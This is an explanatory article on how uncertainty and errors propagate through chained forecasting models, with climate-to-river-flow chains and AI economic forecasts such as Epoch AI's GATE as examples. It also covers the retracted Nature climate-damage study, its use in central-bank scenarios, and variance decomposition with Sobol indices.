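# How uncertainty passes through chained forecasting models, and how the choice of the next model changes the conclusion

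## What a chained forecast is and where its uncertainty comes from

A **chained forecast** uses the output of one model as the input of another, once or several times. Hydrologists forecast how much water a river will carry late in this century this way because no single model covers every step from emissions to river flow. AI researchers and economists do much the same when they estimate how a given growth in computing power will affect employment or economic output.

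Each model in the chain is a **stage**, with its own inputs, parameters (the numbers inside its equations) and form. A quantity that one stage passes to the next is a **linking variable**. Upstream stages come earlier in the chain and downstream stages come later. Different specialists usually build the stages and test them separately. For example, climate modellers compare simulated temperatures with thermometer records, and hydrologists compare simulated flows with river gauges. Nobody can yet test the final output of the whole chain, because it describes conditions decades ahead.

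### A climate chain and an AI chain

*Climate change impacts on groundwater hydrology* (Refsgaard, Sonnenborg and colleagues, 2016) describes a climate chain that Danish researchers ran. The chain starts from an emission scenario, which is an assumed future course of greenhouse gas emissions. A global climate model turns that scenario into temperature, rainfall and other variables for the whole planet, on a grid too coarse for a single river basin. Downscaling adds the local detail. The Danish researchers downscaled with regional climate models that had grid cells 25 kilometres across, each taking the conditions at its edges from a global model.

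Simulated rainfall still differs systematically from measured rainfall, so bias correction then adjusts it. One method calculates the change in simulated climate for each month between a reference period and the future, and applies that change to the observed record. Another adjusts the simulated rainfall so that its distribution matches the observed one. The hydrological model then uses the corrected daily rainfall, temperature and evaporation to compute how water moves over the land, through soil and rock, and into the river, which gives the river flow.

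The AI chain has a similar structure. A fully worked example is *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its first stage converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", the number of computing operations available after adjusting for better algorithms. GATE then measures capability by the size of the largest training run, plus a bonus for extra computation used when the trained system runs. It uses capability to derive the share of labour tasks that AI can automate, and a macroeconomic stage uses that share to derive economic output.

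Other AI forecasts use a benchmark score (a result on a standard test for AI systems) or a time horizon as the linking variable for capability. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The last stage may also concern safety instead of economics, such as how a given level of capability affects the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

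Unlike the plain climate chain, GATE forms a loop, because part of the output at the end returns to the top as new investment in AI. Climate chains can have loops too. The Danish researchers also coupled a regional climate model to a hydrological model, and the two exchanged data every 30 minutes of simulated time. An error in a loop can come back to the stage where it began.

### Five sources of uncertainty

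**Data error** is a mistake or gap in the measurements used to build, tune or test a stage. For example, a rain gauge can miss part of the rain in high wind. Such an error enters the climate chain twice, because both bias correction and the tuning of the hydrological model rely on observed rainfall. In the AI chain, the measurements are largely test scores, which are misleading if the test questions were in the system's training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a possible case. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which raises the suspicion that the test was in its training data. Comparisons with people can also be faulty, because many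 baselines for human performance lack rigour.

**Parameter uncertainty** means not knowing the right values of the numbers inside a model whose form is taken as given. A hydrological model needs a figure for how easily water passes through each layer of ground. Nobody can measure that everywhere, so hydrologists tune it until the simulated flow fits the record, and several sets of values may fit about equally well. In GATE, one such number is the amount of training computation at which AI could do essentially every task in the economy. Its place in the automation equation shows how much can hang on it:

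share automated = s + (1 − s) × (log C − log L) / (log T − log L)

Here C is the capability reached so far, in computing operations, T is the level needed for full automation, s is the share of tasks automated at the start, and L is the level at which the share begins to rise. The share stays at s below L and is 1 above T. Epoch AI sets L a fixed number of powers of ten below T. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 10%, T is 10^30 and L is 10^26. A system at 10^28 is then halfway between L and T on a logarithmic scale, so the share is 55%. If T is raised to 10^32 and the gap is kept the same, L becomes 10^28 and the share for the same system falls to 10%.

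**Structural uncertainty** means not knowing which form of model is right, so that several defensible models could fill the same stage. In the Danish work, researchers built six hydrological models of one area that were identical except for the geology, because the evidence allowed six different interpretations of the underground layers. In the AI chain, the equation above is a structural choice. Epoch AI chose a straight line on a logarithmic scale for its simplicity, and notes that any other curve from computation to automation could replace it. Using a single measure of effective compute is another structural choice, since it treats algorithms that do existing work with less computation and algorithms that make new work possible as the same kind of progress.

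Whether an uncertainty is about parameters or structure depends on how the modeller built the model. GATE, for example, uses a single constant for how well AI and human labour can replace each other. That constant is a parameter, and a user can try other values. But Epoch AI expects the real relation to be more complex and to change over time, which no constant can represent. Running a model across the plausible range of its parameters is therefore useful, but it doesn't resolve the uncertainty about its structure.

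**Scenario uncertainty** is uncertainty about how events outside the model will unfold. Future emissions depend on what governments, firms and households decide, and Refsgaard and colleagues note that natural science cannot reduce that uncertainty. In AI forecasting, scenario uncertainty comes from policy and investment. A government might cap the size of training runs, tax hardware or subsidise research, and GATE's users can impose each of these. Many AI forecasts also take investment from outside as a scenario, but GATE computes it by assuming that an ideal planner spends whatever best serves consumption over time. Uncertainty about investment then becomes structural, because it concerns whether real investors behave like the planner.

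**Natural variability** is the part of the outcome that would differ from one run of history to the next even if every model were right. Two runs of the same climate model, with the same emissions but slightly different starting states of the atmosphere, can diverge widely. The AI chain has only a loose equivalent in unexpected breakthroughs or disappointments. GATE has an optional setting for these, which assigns probabilities to several possible relations between computation and automation and lets the planner learn to tell them apart as events unfold. But that setting describes ignorance of a fixed fact more than it describes chance.

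More research can reduce ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) but not chance (aleatory uncertainty), which planners have to live with. *The uncertainty cascade in model fusion* argues that much of the uncertainty in environmental decisions, especially those that rely on chains of models, is ignorance, which is hard to express as a probability. Ignorance is, if anything, a larger part of the uncertainty in AI forecasts, which have a short record and only one history to learn from.

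### The cascade of uncertainty

Climate researchers call the build-up of uncertainty along a chain a "cascade of uncertainty". *Aggregation and the Cascade of Uncertainty*, a section of the 2001 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), traces the phrase to a 1983 publication by the climatologist Stephen Schneider. It credits a rival phrase, "uncertainty explosion", to Henderson-Sellers ten years later, though *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty* (Smith, Wilby and colleagues, 2018) credits Schneider with that one too. Both phrases reflect a practical worry that if an analyst carries the upper and lower limits from each stage into the next, the range of possible impacts commonly becomes too wide for planning. The IPCC added that the distribution at the end of a chain may look quite different from the distributions of its links. It also said that nobody had yet carried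 a full set of distributions from emissions through to a damage function, the equation that converts a change in climate into an economic loss.

The best-known picture of the cascade is a pyramid in Wilby and Dessai's *Robust adaptation to climate change* (2010). It widens from future society at the top, through emissions, climate models and impact models, to local impacts and the measures people take against them. Smith and colleagues hold that the same picture fits any sequence of models, in economics as well as environmental science.

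The pyramid conflates the number of paths through the chain with the width of the final range. Each stage that offers a choice multiplies the number of paths, but the range need not widen at the same rate. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, objects in Climate Lab Book's *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections* that the layers are not equally important, that their importance depends on the region, period and variable, and that the uncertainty might even shrink for some impacts.

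The full cascade takes so much computing because it has so many paths. Refsgaard and colleagues describe a British study with two emission scenarios, two global climate models, two downscaling methods, two hydrological models and two sets of parameters. Crossing all of these would give 32 combinations. A Canadian study had two scenarios, five global models, five starting states, four downscaling methods, three hydrological models and ten parameter sets, which would give 6,000. Both studies were exceptionally thorough, and Refsgaard and colleagues knew of no study that had quantified every source of uncertainty from emissions to river. Smith and colleagues call the complete analysis "unattainable", even for the large international projects that pool their models.

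Researchers usually run an **ensemble**, a set of models or runs that shows how much the answers vary, with a few members at each stage. Some researchers carry only the most extreme cases forward to bracket the outcome. This saves effort, but it works only if extreme inputs give extreme outputs at the next stage. Others pick a sample meant to represent the whole, but Smith and colleagues complain that the number and choice of members are often arbitrary.

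For their climate stage, the Danish researchers used 11 pairings of a global with a regional climate model, all under one emission scenario. They examined bias correction, geology and the other sources in separate studies, and left out the parameters of the hydrological model because others had studied them at length. This approach was sensible and let them compare many situations. But the range from those 11 pairings includes no scenario uncertainty, and separate studies cannot reveal an **interaction**, the part of the spread that arises only from particular combinations of choices at two stages. Natural variability is also often left out. Hawkins found that many climate models had supplied only one run for each emission pathway, which doesn't show how much another run would have differed.

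A small ensemble also leaves out the models that nobody has built. If its members share a simplification, their agreement is weak evidence that the simplification does no harm. AI forecasting is much more vulnerable to this problem than hydrology. Sarma and colleagues find that single teams or individuals typically produce the influential models, with little independent replication and few competing designs. When each stage has only one model, a forecaster can still vary the models' parameters and publish a wide range, but that range doesn't include structural uncertainty, only parameter uncertainty.

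### How wide the range is, and whether the answer changes

It is easy to confuse how wide a chained forecast's final range is with whether its conclusion changes when one stage is replaced. Suppose a town needs a summer flow of at least 10 cubic metres per second from its river. Engineers run a set of climate projections through hydrological model A and get flows between 16 and 30, a wide range in which every value meets the town's need. When they run the same projections through model B, they get a narrower range, between 7 and 9, and every value means a shortage. Replacing only the hydrological model reversed the conclusion.

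Pooling the runs would hide this. The combined range is 7 to 30, and if the two sets centre on 23 and 8 and count equally, the average is 15.5, which is comfortably above the town's need but is a flow that no run produced. Whether replacing a model matters depends on the threshold as much as on the models. Had the town needed only 5 cubic metres, the choice between A and B would have changed the figures but not the decision.

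The same question arises at the economic stage of the AI chain. GATE lets users assume either that workers whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks or that they never move. Epoch AI regards the first assumption as possibly too aggressive about the pace of economic change and the second as extremely conservative. Someone who wants to know whether growth will pass a certain rate has to look at the two results separately, because a single band covering both cannot show whether the answer depends on the assumption about workers.

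**Uncertainty analysis** estimates how far the final result could vary, given what is uncertain in the inputs and models. **Sensitivity analysis** estimates how much of that variation comes from each input or choice. Variance decomposition, one form of sensitivity analysis, divides the spread among the stages and their interactions. Neither uncertainty analysis nor sensitivity analysis can show whether a model left out of the ensemble would reverse the conclusion, because both cover only the models included. A stage that contributes little to the spread can still change the conclusion if the result is close to the threshold.

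## How an error in one stage grows, shrinks or cancels in the next

An upstream error rarely reaches the end of a chain at its original size. Each later stage enlarges it, shrinks it or leaves it unchanged, depending mostly on how strongly that stage's output responds to its input.

### The slope of the next stage

Suppose a stage turns an input x into an output f(x), and the stage before it supplies a value that is wrong by a small amount e. Over a short enough stretch, almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line. So f(x + e) is close to f(x) plus e times the slope of the curve at x. This gives a first-order rule, meaning one that ignores the bend in the curve:

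output error ≈ slope of the stage × input error

A stage amplifies an error when its output responds strongly to its input, and damps it when the response is weak. Input and output usually come in different units, such as degrees and dollars, so percentages are easier to compare. Economists call the percentage change in output for a 1% change in input the elasticity. If economic damage grows with the square of warming, the elasticity is 2, and a forecast that overstates warming by 10% overstates damage by about 20% (exactly 21%). Elasticities multiply along a chain, so a 10% error that passes through stages with elasticities of 2, 0.5 and 1.5 becomes about 20%, then 10%, then 15%.

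The same error can change a stage's output a lot for some inputs and not at all for others. In GATE's automation equation, with the illustrative values from earlier, 10% of tasks are automated at the start, the share begins to rise at 10^26 computing operations, and it reaches 100% at 10^30. Between those two levels, each tenfold increase in compute adds 22.5 percentage points. Someone who overestimates a system's effective compute tenfold when the true value is 10^28 will therefore put the share at 77.5% instead of 55%. The same tenfold error changes nothing at 10^31, because the share is already 100%, or at 10^24, because the share hasn't begun to rise.

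The rule fails when an error is large enough to reach a part of the curve with a different slope. GATE's curve is flat at 10^25.5, so the rule gives an output error of zero there. But a tenfold overestimate moves the input to 10^26.5, where the curve has begun to rise, and the share comes out at about 21% instead of 10%.

Flat stages also make a chain harder to check. If very different inputs give nearly the same output, a correct output is weak evidence that the input was right.

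Errors can also cancel. A climate model that runs 2 °C too warm in both the reference period and the future still gives the right change between them. Hydrologists can therefore use such a model if they apply only the simulated change to the observed record and the model's bias stays the same as the climate warms.

Tuning a model to faulty input can make two errors cancel, so that correcting the input later makes the forecast worse. Suppose 100 millimetres of rain fall on a river basin, the gauges catch only 90, and the river carries away 50. A hydrologist who tunes a model to these records will conclude that 40 millimetres evaporate, when the true figure is 50. The two errors offset each other and the simulated flow is correct. If a colleague then corrects the rainfall data, the model subtracts 40 from 100 and gives a flow of 60, which is 20% too high.

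### Why an average input can give the wrong average output

Forecasters often save effort by running a chain of models on the average value of each input. This gives the correct average output if every stage is linear, but generally not if any stage is nonlinear, even when the average inputs are exactly right.

Suppose damage equals the square of warming, in arbitrary units. Expected warming is 3 °C, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of the possible values from their average) of 1 °C. Damage at the average warming is 9, but the expected damage is 10. To see why, let warming be 3 + e, where e is the departure from the average. Damage is then 9 + 6e + e². The 6e term averages zero because departures above and below the average balance, but e² averages 1, the square of the standard deviation. For example, if 2 °C and 4 °C are equally likely, the damages are 4 and 16, which average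 10 because the extra degree adds 7 to the damage at 3 °C and the missing degree removes only 5.

A similar correction works approximately for other smooth curves:

average output ≈ output at the average input + ½ × curvature × variance

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes (the second derivative), and variance is the square of the standard deviation. For squared damage the curvature is 2, so the formula gives 9 + 1 = 10. If the standard deviation doubles to 2 °C, expected damage rises to 13, even though the best estimate of warming hasn't changed.

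When a stage's output levels off, the bias is in the opposite direction. Suppose a system's effective compute is equally likely to be 10^29 or 10^31. GATE's equation gives shares of 77.5% and 100%, which average about 89%, but a single run at the logarithmic midpoint of 10^30 gives 100%.

A forecaster who runs only the central case can still report a correct median. If a stage has one input and its output always rises with that input, the median input gives the median output. So if median warming is also 3 °C, median damage is still 9. But it would be a mistake to call this the expected (average) damage, which is the figure needed to compare costs and benefits.

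Variation can cause the same bias even without uncertainty. Estrada, Tol and Botzen (2025), in *Economic consequences of spatial variation and temporal variability of climate change*, point out that the damage functions in integrated assessment models, which join a simplified climate to a simplified economy, leave out variation in climate change between places and over time, and warn that this may bias both the estimates and the policy advice. If damage equals the square of warming, a world in which half the regions warm by 2 °C and half by 4 °C suffers an average damage of 10, but a damage function that uses the global mean gives 9.

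### Several errors at once

When a stage has two uncertain inputs, the error in its output depends on whether the input errors are related. Suppose one input adds a typical error of 3 units to the output and another adds 4. If the errors are independent, an overestimate in one often offsets an underestimate in the other, and the typical combined error is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If they are perfectly correlated, so that both inputs are too high or too low together, it is 7. But if the stage subtracts one input from the other, perfectly correlated errors partly cancel, leaving 1. A climate model's constant bias cancels in the same way when one of its simulated temperatures is subtracted from another.

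Many chains multiply their inputs. Suppose a forecast is the product of four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that the true value has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying between half and double the estimate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, where each input has a typical error of one doubling. If the four errors are independent, they combine to √4 = 2 doublings, so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 4. If they are perfectly correlated, they add up to 4 doublings, or a factor of 16.

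Real errors usually fall between these cases. If each pair of errors has a correlation r, the product of n factors is uncertain by √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)) doublings. The table gives this uncertainty as a factor.

| Factors, each uncertain by a factor of 2 | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | about 9 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | about 105 | 512 |

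The square root also means that the largest independent error dominates. If one of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other three still by a factor of 2 each, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 13. Knowing those three perfectly would reduce that only to 10, so refining them would help little.

Assuming that errors in different stages are independent is convenient but often wrong, because stages share data and assumptions. In the climate chain, for example, the same rainfall records enter twice. A forecaster who believes that AI progress is fast may choose high values for the growth of computing power, the improvement of algorithms and the speed at which firms adopt AI. If that belief is mistaken, all three values are too high. This is a particular danger in AI forecasting, where a single team often builds the whole chain. Shared errors also matter for estimates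 of catastrophic risk that multiply a series of probabilities.

### A date for an AI milestone

A common AI forecast asks when systems will reach some time horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the calculation is short:

months until the threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold / current horizon)

The logarithm to base 2 is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the threshold. For illustration, suppose the current horizon is 12 hours, the threshold is 2,000 hours (about a year of full-time work) and the doubling time is 4 months. The threshold is then about 167 times the current horizon, or about 7.4 doublings, which would take about 30 months.

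If the current horizon is 6 hours, the systems need one more doubling, which adds 4 months. A factor-of-2 error in the starting point therefore changes the time to reach the threshold by about 14%. Raising the threshold to 4,000 hours also adds 4 months, and raising it to 20,000 hours adds only about 13. This stage is insensitive to both values because it depends on their logarithms.

An error in the doubling time does not shrink in this way. Each extra month of doubling time adds 7.4 months to the answer, so a doubling time of 7 months instead of 4 gives about 52 months instead of 30. A longer doubling time also changes the effect of the other inputs, because halving the current horizon then adds 7 months instead of 4. Forecasts can move much further if the doubling time changes during the forecast period.

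The same uncertainty in doubling time gives a much wider range when forecasting how capable systems will be on a given date than when forecasting when they will reach a given threshold. After 30 months, a 4-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 2,200 hours and a 7-month doubling time gives about 230. These horizons differ by a factor of 9, while the times needed to reach a given horizon differ by less than a factor of 2.

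Errors in the current horizon and the doubling time are seldom independent, because forecasters estimate both from the same tests. The example has so far treated them as independent. Suppose researchers measured a horizon of 1.5 hours a year ago and 12 hours today, which is one doubling every 4 months. If the latest test was too easy and the true horizon today is 6 hours, the doubling time is 6 months, and the systems are also one doubling further from the target. The forecast rises by about 21 months, to about 50. The same factor-of-2 error would add only 4 months if it left the doubling time unchanged.

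### A damage estimate that hung on one country

A climate estimate shows how these effects combine in practice. In *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, 2024), Kotz, Levermann and Wenz fitted a regression to 40 years of economic and weather records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall affect a region's economic growth. They then applied the estimated effects to projections of future climate. They concluded that world income would be 19% lower within 26 years than without climate impacts (likely range 11% to 29%), whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. They put the damage at six times the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C, and their figure of $38 trillion a year in damages received wide press coverage.

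PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to Uzbekistan's data for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity rates, which adjust for price differences between countries. The figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistics agency, so the series had a break in 2000. According to Fergana's *Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts*, the dataset showed Uzbekistan's output falling by nearly 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by over 90% in 2010. In the World Bank figures that Fergana cites for comparison, annual growth ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%. PIK's explanation accounts for the break in 2000 but not for the jump in 2010.

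Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the fault by removing one country at a time and repeating the calculation, the Daily Herald reports. Removing any country except Uzbekistan changed the projected losses only slightly. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to The Times of Central Asia.

Hsiang had not expected so small a country to have such an effect on so large a dataset. The effect arose partly because least squares, the standard way to fit this kind of regression, minimises the sum of the squared misses. A miss of 90 percentage points therefore counts 900 times as much as a miss of 3, and a few extreme values can shift the whole fit. The next stage applied the resulting estimates to every region. A fault in one country's records thus became an error shared by all the projections, which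 averaging over many regions cannot remove.

The slope rule also explains why the gap grew with time, from 13 percentage points in 2050 to 39 in 2100. The projection multiplies the estimated effects by the amount of climate change, so an error in those effects produces a larger error in the projection as climate change increases.

### The authors' reply

Kotz and his co-authors accepted the criticism of the data and revised their analysis, but said their main conclusions still held. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) lowers the estimated mid-century loss from 19% to 17%, and damages from $38 trillion to $32 trillion. Estimated damages fell from six times the cost of limiting warming to about five times.

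Removing Uzbekistan cut the loss to 6%, while correcting its figures cut it only to 17%. When the authors corrected the figures, they also dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources and added a regression term to control for economic trends unrelated to climate. PIK reports that all the changes together lowered the median from 18.8% to 17.4%, but does not say how much each contributed. The changes are defensible, but they mean that the revised figure comes from a different model as well as from better data.

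The authors also tested the revised model without Uzbekistan. They found that it was less sensitive than before and that the results fell inside the main range of uncertainty. This is only partly reassuring, because the revised range runs from 6% to 31%. Even the 6% that the critics obtained from the original model would lie at its edge.

The critics drew different lessons from the error. Retraction Watch (2025) quotes Bearpark and his colleagues as finding that the estimate without Uzbekistan "aligns closely with previous literature", which still means a loss, but a smaller one. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, stressed that the corrected damages were not statistically different from zero at any point this century. Damages could still be above zero, because a result of that kind shows only that the data, used in this way, cannot determine how large they are.

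### Regions that rise and fall together

In *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (2025), Christof Schötz, of the Technical University of Munich and PIK itself, criticised the width of the range rather than its centre. He pointed out that Kotz and his co-authors had divided countries into about 20 regions each on average, which gave them roughly ten times as many observations as a study of whole countries. Their uncertainty calculation treated the regions as independent. If regions in the same country rise and fall together, the extra observations add much less information than that calculation assumed.

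Schötz examined the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the regression leaves unexplained. Their average correlation was 0.65 between regions of the same country and about zero between regions of different countries, though it was 0.30 between regions of different European Union countries. Weather explains little of the variation in growth, so the residuals still contain the effects of events such as a recession or a change of government, which tend to affect a whole country.

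For estimating an average, 20 regions with a correlation of 0.65 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent regions, according to the formula behind the table above (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65)). The loss in the actual regression is smaller to the extent that the weather differs within a country, but it is still large. When Schötz allowed for correlation within countries, annual mean temperature, the most important variable in the original study, no longer had a statistically significant effect. Kotz and his co-authors had found that high-emission and low-emission futures would become distinguishable in 2049, but in Schötz's version this didn't happen before 2100.

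The authors agreed that they had understated the uncertainty. Their revision allows for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, which did not change the median but widened the likely range from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK (2025) defended the cut-off in a statement to Retraction Watch, saying that correlations weaken with distance. The institute added that the authors also show how the range changes with a 1,000-kilometre limit or with whole countries as the unit.

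Schötz told Retraction Watch that this did not resolve his objection, because the correlation comes from sharing an economic zone, not from proximity. His figures support this. Regions of the same country had an average correlation of 0.65 when they were less than 1,000 kilometres apart and 0.66 when they were further apart. For regions in different countries, the average was only 0.17 even within 1,000 kilometres. Correlation may therefore appear to weaken with distance largely because distant regions are more often in different countries. A limit of 500 kilometres treats Russian regions further apart than that as independent, although Schötz found an average correlation of 0.74 among Russian regions. However, he calculated these figures from the original regression, and the corrected data and extra trend term may have changed them. The version of the revised analysis that groups regions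 by country answers his objection better than the one the authors chose as their main result.

These errors affect some conclusions more than others. Removing Uzbekistan lowers the estimated loss from 19 to 6 percent. If the damage in dollars fell in the same proportion, it would still be nearly twice the cost of limiting warming, so the claim that damages exceed costs holds even with a very large error in the central estimate. That claim is less secure if Schötz is right, because the range would then reach down to zero and include damages smaller than the costs. The claim that emission choices begin to make a measurable difference in 2049 depends entirely on the width of the range, and it fails if he is right.

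The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The retraction notice, as quoted by Retraction Watch, describes the changes as "too substantial for a correction". In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors and the institute took full responsibility and thanked the critics by name. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that most journals would have accepted a correction, and that *Nature* required a new submission because the global result was so sensitive to one small economy.

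### The estimate in central-bank scenarios

By then other modellers had built the estimate into their own chains. The most important of these chains belonged to the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors that publishes climate scenarios for banks and their supervisors to use in assessing financial risk. In November 2024 the network adopted a damage function from the Kotz paper for Phase V, the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios. The function included more aspects of climate than average temperature, and it allowed a shock to depress growth for some years but not permanently.

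NGFS (2024) acknowledged that losses from gradual climate change had "significantly increased" as a result. *New NGFS scenarios*, by researchers at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, puts global damages from physical risk at two to four times those in the previous edition, depending on the scenario. Part of that increase came from higher projected temperatures, but the full increase is about the same size as the reduction that Bearpark and his colleagues obtained by leaving out Uzbekistan, though the two comparisons use different models and scenarios.

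The error in the damage function reached only the later stages that used it. NGFS (2025) lists the outputs that contain the Kotz estimates. They include all physical damage results from NiGEM, a model of the world economy, whether alone or combined with the costs of moving to a low-carbon economy. They also include the "Integrated Physical Damages" runs of REMIND-MAgPIE, a model of energy, land use and the economy. In those runs the damage alters the path of the low-carbon transition, so an error in the damage function also affects results about the transition. The other transition results, the short-term scenarios and the estimates for extreme events do not use the Kotz function, so an error in it does not change them.

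After the critiques appeared in August 2025, the network posted a notice on its Phase V page (NGFS, 2024) saying that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That was a fair description of the median but less fair for the lower end of the range, which had dropped from 11% to 6%. The drop matters to anyone testing a bank against both mild and severe outcomes. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) advised users to bear it in mind when they applied Phase V, but did not announce that it was withdrawing the affected outputs. It promised a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026, and said that a new independent scientific committee would advise on it.

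Besides central banks, US government agencies and the World Bank also used the projections in financial planning, according to The Times of Central Asia. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends that banks and others draw on a pool of damage projections instead of a single study, which would have limited the harm here. But a pool protects against this kind of error only to the extent that its studies are independent, and studies that rely on the same economic dataset would repeat the same fault.

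In July 2026 the NGFS made better long-term and short-term scenarios part of one of its three priorities for 2026 and 2027. The publications it listed between April and 19 October 2026 did not include the next edition, Phase VI. PIK had given no timetable for resubmitting the paper, and no peer-reviewed replacement seems to have appeared by October 2026. The latest long-term NGFS estimates of damage from gradual warming available to central banks were still based on the retracted paper.

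## How much of the spread each stage accounts for

An ensemble shows how much a chain's final results differ, but not which stage causes the differences. To find that out, researchers use variance decomposition, in which they run combinations of models and compare the averages. This helps them decide what to study next. If most of the range in river flows comes from the climate models, for example, a better hydrological model will do little to narrow it.

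### Four runs of a two-stage chain

Take a chain with two upstream models, A and B, and two downstream models, X and Y. The four possible runs give these results, in arbitrary units:

| | Upstream model A | Upstream model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream model X | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Downstream model Y | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Average | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The runs AX, BX, AY and BY differ from the overall average of 20 by −10, 0, −10 and 20. The squares of these differences add up to 100 + 0 + 100 + 400 = 600, which is the total sum of squares to divide among the stages.

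The averages for A and B are 10 and 30. Each is 10 away from the overall average of 20, and there are four runs, so the upstream part is 4 × 10² = 400. The averages for X and Y are 15 and 25, each 5 away from the overall average, so the downstream part is 4 × 5² = 100.

That leaves 100 for the interaction. Runs with B average 10 above the overall mean and runs with Y average 5 above it, so BY would give 35 if the two effects added up. It gives 40. The other three runs also differ from their additive values by 5, and 4 × 5² = 100. The upstream stage therefore accounts for two thirds of the spread, the downstream stage for one sixth and the interaction for one sixth. Statisticians call this calculation analysis of variance, or ANOVA.

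In this chain, replacing X with Y doubles the result if the input comes from B but changes nothing if it comes from A. An analyst who changes one stage at a time can miss this. Starting from AX, which gives 10, she switches A to B and gets 20, then goes back to AX, switches X to Y and gets 10 again. She concludes that the downstream model makes no difference and expects BY to give 20, when it actually gives 40. If she had started from BY, switching Y to X would have lowered the result from 40 to 20.

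Changing one component at a time covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the chain grows. With five climate models, 13 hydrological models and four emission scenarios, it covers only 20 of 260. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, say that most sensitivity studies still change one factor at a time or make only small changes around a central case. They attribute this partly to a lack of skills, resources or awareness, but they also suspect reluctance, because a proper analysis may show that the model is too uncertain to be much use for policy.

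The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. If AY were 20 instead of 10, Y would give twice the result of X with either upstream model. Switching from X to Y would then add 10 to A's result and 20 to B's, which is an interaction in the original units. On a logarithmic scale, the switch would add the same amount to both, so there would be no interaction. In chains that multiply their stages, an interaction may therefore reflect only the choice of scale.

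### First-order and total indices

The table contains a choice between two models at each stage, but a parameter can take any value in a range. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', apply the same idea to both cases. Let y be the output, x_i one uncertain input (a parameter or the choice of model for a stage), E an average and V a variance. The first-order index is

S_i = V(E(y | x_i)) / V(y)

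E(y | x_i) is the average output when x_i has a given value and everything else varies. For the upstream stage in the table, these averages are 10 and 30. If all four runs are equally likely, the variance of the two averages is 100 and the variance of the output is 600 / 4 = 150, so the upstream index is 100 / 150 = 0.67. The downstream index is 25 / 150 = 0.17. ANOVA gave the same shares.

A first-order index is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone could learn the true value of that input. It is therefore the right index for deciding what to research first. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the input:

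T_i = E(V(y | all inputs except x_i)) / V(y)

To calculate the total index of x_i, the analyst holds every other input constant, measures the remaining variance, and averages it over the possible values of those other inputs. With X downstream, the upstream models give 10 and 20, which have a variance of 25. With Y downstream, they give 10 and 40, which have a variance of 225. The average is 125 and the total variance is 150, so the total index of the upstream stage is 125 / 150 = 0.83. The downstream stage has a total index of 0.33.

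Each total index exceeds its first-order index by 0.17, the interaction's share of the spread. The two total indices add up to more than 1 because both include this share. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) points out that when the two kinds of index are close for every input, an analyst can read the shares almost directly from the first-order indices.

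An input can matter even if its first-order index is zero. Suppose that in one climate model a river's flow rises by 10% under low emissions and by 30% under high emissions, while in another it falls by 10% and 30%. The average change is zero under both scenarios, so the scenario's first-order index is zero. Yet high emissions triple the change in either model. The scenario's total index is 0.2, all from its interaction with the climate model. Puy and colleagues therefore use the total index to decide which inputs an analyst can safely fix at one value.

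Total indices also take less computation than a full decomposition, which has 2^k − 1 terms for k inputs (3 for two inputs, 1,023 for ten). A common sampling design estimates all the first-order and total indices with N × (k + 2) model runs, where N is the sample size. With 24 inputs and a sample size of 1,000, that is still 26,000 runs.

In *Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for a Large-Scale Climate Impact and Adaptation Model*, Oyebamiji, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied a chain of ten simplified models that covers farming, forests, water, flooding and other sectors across Europe. The 24 inputs included the emission scenario, the climate model, population and crop yields. They ran the chain about 30,000 times, which took about 42 days of computer time. They then used the results to train an emulator, a fast statistical substitute for the chain, and analysed that instead. An emulator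 makes the analysis practical, but it is another model with its own errors.

Treating all the parameters of a stage as a group gives one figure per stage. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) gives the index for a group of two inputs as S_1 + S_2 + S_12, where S_12 is the share of the spread due to their interaction. Interactions within a stage then count towards that stage, and only interactions between stages remain separate.

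### Nine river basins

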